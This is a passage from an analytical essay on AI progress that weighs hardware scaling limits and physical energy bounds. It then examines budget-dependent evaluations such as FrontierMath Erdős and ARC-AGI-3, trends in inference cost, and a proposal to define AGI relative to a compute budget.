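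Nvidia's published figures for its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most large models, show that arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory speed. The V100 of 2017 could do about 140 16-bit operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from its main memory, and the B200 of 2024 can do about 280. A model writing a reply for one person uses each two-byte parameter for only two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the B200's arithmetic circuits would sit idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Serving hundreds of people at once removes much of this idle time, because the chip can use each parameter many times after fetching it.

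Dettmers thinks GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once, such as faster memory and numbers stored in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 reduces the resources each operation needs, but there isn't much left to cut after 4. He expects the gains from connecting chips more efficiently to run out in 2026 or 2027.

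Hardware limits matter because each equal improvement in a model takes several times more compute than the last. Suppose it takes ten times more. The cost stays the same if compute also becomes ten times cheaper, but if the price stops falling, the next three improvements multiply the cost by 1,000. Dettmers wrote on this basis in December 2025 that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

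His conclusion about AGI goes further than this argument. He defines AGI to include physical work, and thinks robots will learn slowly because data from the physical world are so expensive to collect. He also says that the transformer, the standard design for language models, is close to physically optimal. Showing that it moves data efficiently would not rule out another design that learns more from the same amount of calculation.

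The main gap in Dettmers's argument is better algorithms, as his own work illustrates. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter programming model that, on a particular company's code, could match or beat the larger model that produced its training data. His group began with 32 GPUs. Dettmers also accepts that AI is useful, and wrote in another essay that month that agents should produce more than 90 per cent of code and text.

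### Fu on idle hardware

Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at Together AI, replied a week after *Why AGI Will Not Happen* appeared. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises his argument that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of the FLOP their chips could perform, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 per cent. Fu expects better software, designed together with the hardware, to provide the next order-of-magnitude gain.

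He also calls models a lagging indicator. It takes time to build a cluster of chips, train a model on it and release the model, so the models people were using at the end of 2025 had been trained on older hardware. Clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had hardly begun to affect them.

Raising utilisation from 20 to 60 per cent would triple the useful compute, and even perfect utilisation would only multiply it by five. Actual training compute has been growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year, so tripling it equals about ten months of growth. Fu's whole order of magnitude equals less than two years of growth. Gains of this size could delay the slowdown Dettmers predicts without preventing it.

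The problem Dettmers describes also partly explains the low utilisation, since circuits often stand idle while they wait for data. The two men debated this on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again blamed the separation of memory from processing. Some of the idle 80 per cent comes from badly written software, which people can fix, and some comes from the distance data must travel between memory and processor.

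### The evidence so far

AI progress has not appeared to plateau in 2026. METR, which tests AI systems, times human experts on tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Cotra, who now works at METR, reviewed the early results in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 managed software tasks of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, managed about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted 24 hours for the end of the year and raised her guess to more than 100.

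Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts considerably faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, reversing an earlier expectation that progress would slow. It expects some of the improvement to come from better software around the models, so rapid progress in capability doesn't show that hardware is still improving. Dettmers's two years also don't end until December 2027.

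The evidence on chips counts against Dettmers's claim about 2018. Cotra expected the price of compute to halve about every two and a half years, and Alexander reports that she was nearly right for the five years to 2025. On Nvidia's figures, the B200 does 18 times as many 16-bit operations a second as the V100 for 3.3 times the power. Part of that gain comes from joining two large pieces of silicon into one processor, but none of it comes from using fewer digits. Memory bandwidth rose only ninefold, so Dettmers is right that moving data has become slower relative to arithmetic.

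Cheaper chips also account for less of the growth in compute than his argument suggests. If the price halves every two and a half years, it contributes a factor of 1.3 a year. The remaining factor of 2.7 comes from bigger budgets and longer training runs. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, compute keeps growing at the same rate, and runs get no longer. The cost would pass $100 billion after about 4.6 years if prices kept falling, or after 3.6 years if chips stopped improving. The financial limit is close in both cases, and a complete halt in hardware progress would bring it forward by only a year.

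### How far away are the physical limits?

Gogiu's *The Real Reason Why True AGI Will Never Happen* brings Landauer's limit into the argument about AGI. The limit's relevance depends on how close real chips are to it.

A B200 draws about 1,000 watts and performs at most 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so each operation takes

1,000 / (2.25 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules

That is about 150 million times the Landauer limit of 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for erasing one bit. But a multiplication on an ordinary chip erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, the chip is still about 150,000 times above the limit. A computer that avoided erasing information could in theory go below the limit, though nobody has built a practical one.

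From the V100 to the B200, energy per operation fell by a factor of 5.4 in seven years, halving about every 2.9 years. At that rate, chips would take roughly another 50 years to reach the limit for 1,000 erased bits. Lloyd's limit on speed is even further away, since his one-kilogram computer would perform more than 10³⁵ times as many operations per second as a B200.

Chips have room to improve by a factor of 150,000, and physics guarantees that this improvement will eventually end. An optimist could misuse the first fact and a sceptic the second, since both would be true whether chips stopped improving tomorrow or kept improving until the 2070s.

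The brain is a closer comparison. Dettmers wrote in an older comment that it packs in computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any silicon computer we will ever design, on about 20 watts. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per FLOP, only about 22 times less than the B200. A higher estimate of the brain's computation would make the gap much larger, but Landauer's limit restricts that estimate, because a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10²² FLOP/s for simulating ion channels must therefore include a lot of work that the brain itself doesn't do.

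The electricity supply puts a much tighter limit on forecasts. With B200s running at their full rated speed, Kokotajlo's 10³⁵ FLOP would take about 4.4 × 10²² joules, or roughly 400 years of the world's electricity. Nobody will use that much in the next decade. The forecasts don't require it, though, because better algorithms are expected to reduce the computation needed.

In the table row that goes from 10²³ FLOP to an effective 10³⁵ by 2032, more efficient algorithms contribute a factor of about 400,000, so the actual training run would be about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Spread over a year, the run would need 4.4 gigawatts if the chips ran at full speed, the output of four or five large nuclear reactors, and about 22 gigawatts at 20 per cent utilisation. More efficient chips would reduce both figures. Whether a company could get that much power by 2032 depends on how fast people can build power stations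 and chip factories, and on who will pay for them.

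## What a model can do at a given budget

Forecasts of training compute leave out the computation a trained model uses on each task. Using more computation on a task often improves the result, so a claim that a model "can" prove a theorem or win a game is incomplete without a budget, meaning a limit on tokens, time or money.

### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In August 2026 he picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open, choosing those that seemed hardest and most interesting. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the test that the research group Epoch AI built from these conjectures.

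A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It works without human help or internet access, but has mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, and the attempt ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other leading models solved none. Astra's solutions cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each. Attempting all 68 with a limit of $300 each would cost up to about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

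The mathematician Terence Tao had complained that most evidence about AI and research mathematics doesn't allow this calculation, because companies announce successes but not failures and often don't disclose what they spent. Epoch AI fixed its list of problems in advance, so its results include the failures.

What a model can do on a fixed dollar budget also depends on token prices. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so Epoch AI's software calculated its costs using the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and its failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at Astra's true prices, which excluded a third solution that cost $405. At Sol's prices, it would have cost a little over $200, and the score would have been 3 of 68.

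The budget also has to cover translating the proof into Lean, which can take more work than finding the proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model might therefore find a correct argument and still fail the test because it used up the budget before finishing the translation.

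### Five solutions for $220,000

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
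| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra's score of 2 in 68 estimates how often it solves a problem like these in one $300 attempt, and it allows a fair comparison with other models. Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once over repeated attempts, but Epoch AI doesn't treat that figure as a score because the budgets varied and some problems got more attempts than others.

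The 14 successful attempts cost less than $4,600 altogether, so about 98 per cent of the money went on failed attempts. A company that reported only the cheapest solution to each of the five problems could truthfully say that solving them cost $1,586.

The extra spending did lead to an important result. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture on Problem 1, a question he posed in 1931 about how closely whole numbers can be packed if every subset must have a different sum.

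By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among over 700 proofs that OpenAI released at once. The $300 test was therefore a poor guide to what would be solved within two months. But we can't compare OpenAI's success rate with Astra's 2 in 68 unless OpenAI discloses how many problems it tried and what it spent.

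### Trying again

Repeated sampling means having a model try the same problem several times. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of solving the problem at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. With a 1 per cent success rate and 100 tries, the chance is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent.

If a model answers a question correctly 1 per cent of the time, running it 100 times helps only if somebody can recognise the correct answer. On average, the 100 tries produce one right answer and 99 wrong ones, so an answer chosen at random still has a 1 per cent chance of being right. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 2 per cent of the wrong ones. It will pass about two wrong answers for each right one, so an answer that passes has about a one-in-three chance of being right.

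Lean is nearly ideal for making many attempts at a proof. Epoch AI's checker confirms that the model has proved exactly the required statement from the standard axioms, so a thousand failed attempts would waste money, but none would be mistaken for a valid proof. Proofs written in ordinary language are much harder to check. Adamczewski and Bloom mention another project, First Proof, in which thirty experts refereed 39 solutions by hand and could hardly have refereed a hundred attempts at every problem.

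The formula also applies only if 1 per cent is the chance of success on that particular problem. A model that solves 1 per cent of a large set of problems might always solve the same few and never the rest, in which case retrying adds nothing.

Real models fall somewhere between solving the same problems in every run and being equally likely to solve any problem. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 very hard problems in each of two runs, and 8 different problems in total. If it had been equally likely to solve each problem, the total would have been about 11. Astra's successes on the Erdős problems are more concentrated. If all the attempts in the table had been equally likely to succeed, the 14 successes would have been spread over about 13 different problems instead of 5.

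Astra may still be able to solve the other problems. If it had a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt, 172 attempts in a row would all fail about 18 per cent of the time. Finding out whether it can solve them would take many more attempts, at several hundred dollars each.

### Cost and set-up on the ARC tests

The ARC Prize Foundation makes puzzles whose rules the solver has to work out. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the first set, ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute. The larger runs cost about $3,000 per task, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025).

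ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task because the foundation considers solving problems with few resources part of intelligence. The foundation also runs a contest with strict limits on compute. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry solved 24 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2 benchmark at $0.20 per task, a score that would not seem impressive without the cost.

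ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it can remember. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for each level of reasoning effort. The table rounds the costs to the nearest $1,000.

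| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,000 | 98.4% for $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,000 | 98.4% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

The Provider Adapter runs scored higher and cost less at every effort level. Within each harness, the highest effort level cost the least, probably because a model that thinks harder about each move wastes fewer moves. Total spending is therefore a poor measure of how much thinking a model was allowed to do.

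More reasoning didn't always help. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. Extra resources can't reduce what the best possible program could do, but a particular model may use them badly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people then compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from a different test set-up. That comparison is unfair, but the headline overstates the harness's role. The adapter gave Astra access to its own earlier reasoning, but Astra still had to work out the games.

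ARC Prize now reports both results. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same interface. The Provider Adapter is more informative for predicting what a customer could do with Astra because it uses memory features that OpenAI designed for the model.

The price of human performance also depends on which costs one counts. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The energy their brains used on each game would have cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

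Moves are a resource too, alongside money, because a player gets information in this game only by acting, much as a scientist does by running experiments. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human on 96 per cent of levels.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Gundlach and colleagues combined old price lists with the number of tokens models used on three tests. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attribute a factor of about 3 to better algorithms and most of the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

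The estimates are rough. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price fell by an estimated factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, the estimate was 4.7, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the data don't rule out a price that stayed the same or rose.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the best score costs ten times as much. Among the most cost-efficient models, about half of the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond was associated with higher spending. The effect was much smaller on the other two tests.

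Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. Adjusted for the capability of the models on sale, the price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 59 per cent. The adjusted price didn't measurably fall from January to July 2026. Zhu also withdrew an earlier result about the price per completed task, because the data were too weak to show whether that price had risen or fallen.

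Zhu cites a report in which Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. They look for the cheapest way to reach that level, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of posted prices, including those of expensive models that a careful buyer would avoid. The cheapest way is the better guide to when a capability will become affordable.

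Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. Astra's most expensive solution to an Erdős problem cost $1,384. That cost would fall to $300 in about seven months if it dropped thirteenfold a year, in about 11 months if it dropped fivefold a year, and in three years at Zhu's rate if the number of tokens stayed the same. All of these rates come from easier tests, so applying them to research mathematics is a guess.

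Lower token prices haven't reduced total spending on language models. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending had doubled since late 2025. The economist Torsten Slok attributes this to the Jevons paradox, in which something gets cheaper and people use so much more of it that they spend more overall.

### Choosing a budget for a test

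A large budget makes sense when a single success is valuable. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes AI's recent results in mathematics as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions. A mathematician needs only one proof of a theorem and might gladly pay $1,384 for it. An attacker likewise needs to break into a system only once, so testing a dangerous capability only at a low budget could give false reassurance. Tests at a large budget also give some warning of what models may soon do cheaply.

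A company with a million tasks would need $3 billion at o3's old price of $3,000 each. If people would do the work for less, the company won't use the model just because it scores well. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but somebody has to pay the running cost again for every task. It also observes that the cost of a fixed capability falls fast, so a task that is too expensive to automate this year may become affordable later.

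It would be better to test models at several budgets and publish the results at each one, including the failures. Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish prices and resource use for this reason. Testing at several budgets is expensive, since some SWE-bench Verified runs already cost thousands of dollars, and a small university group may not be able to afford even one.

### Making the budget part of the definition

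Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, proposes that nobody should call a system generally intelligent without stating a budget. The definition has the form

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is the scoring rule, and B is the budget for compute, memory, samples, time and tools. One of the nine conditions is breadth. The system must reach a required score on a large enough share of the tasks, say 95 per cent. Like bounded optimality, the definition judges a system by what it achieves with the resources it has.

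Majumdar argues that unless the claim specifies the budget B, whether it is true depends on the amount of computation. Astra's results support this, since it solved different numbers of Erdős problems at different levels of spending. The Erdős test also shows that the proposal is practical, because the test specifies the tasks, the scoring rule and the budget, and weights every task equally.

The paper's theorems do less to support the proposal. Most of them concern changes in the mix of tasks, and none shows how a system's status changes with its budget. The proof also doesn't establish Majumdar's claim that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can make a system stop qualifying. If a system is allowed to fail on 5 per cent of tasks and currently fails on 1 per cent, the mix has to shift by more than 4 percentage points before the system fails the breadth condition.

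Majumdar then uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is an AGI. Under Rice's theorem, no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, but the theorem relies on the fact that some programs run forever. A system with a time limit has to stop, and Majumdar's definition requires such a limit. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a test when there are finitely many tasks, because a tester can run the system on each one until its budget runs out. If there are too many tasks to try, a random sample is enough for most purposes. A system that passes all 300 of 300 randomly chosen tasks very probably fails on fewer than 1 per cent of the full set.

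Majumdar also calls forecasts of AGI a category error unless they specify the tasks. This is too strict, because a forecaster can define the event by its effects instead. Cotra's definition of transformative AI, for example, depends on how fast the economy grows.

The proposal is still a good rule for reporting results, but the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that the system A has to include the harness as well as the model. Astra would pass a 95 per cent threshold with one harness and fail it with the other. A budget in dollars also needs either a date and a price list or a token count, because $300 will buy a different amount of computation next year.
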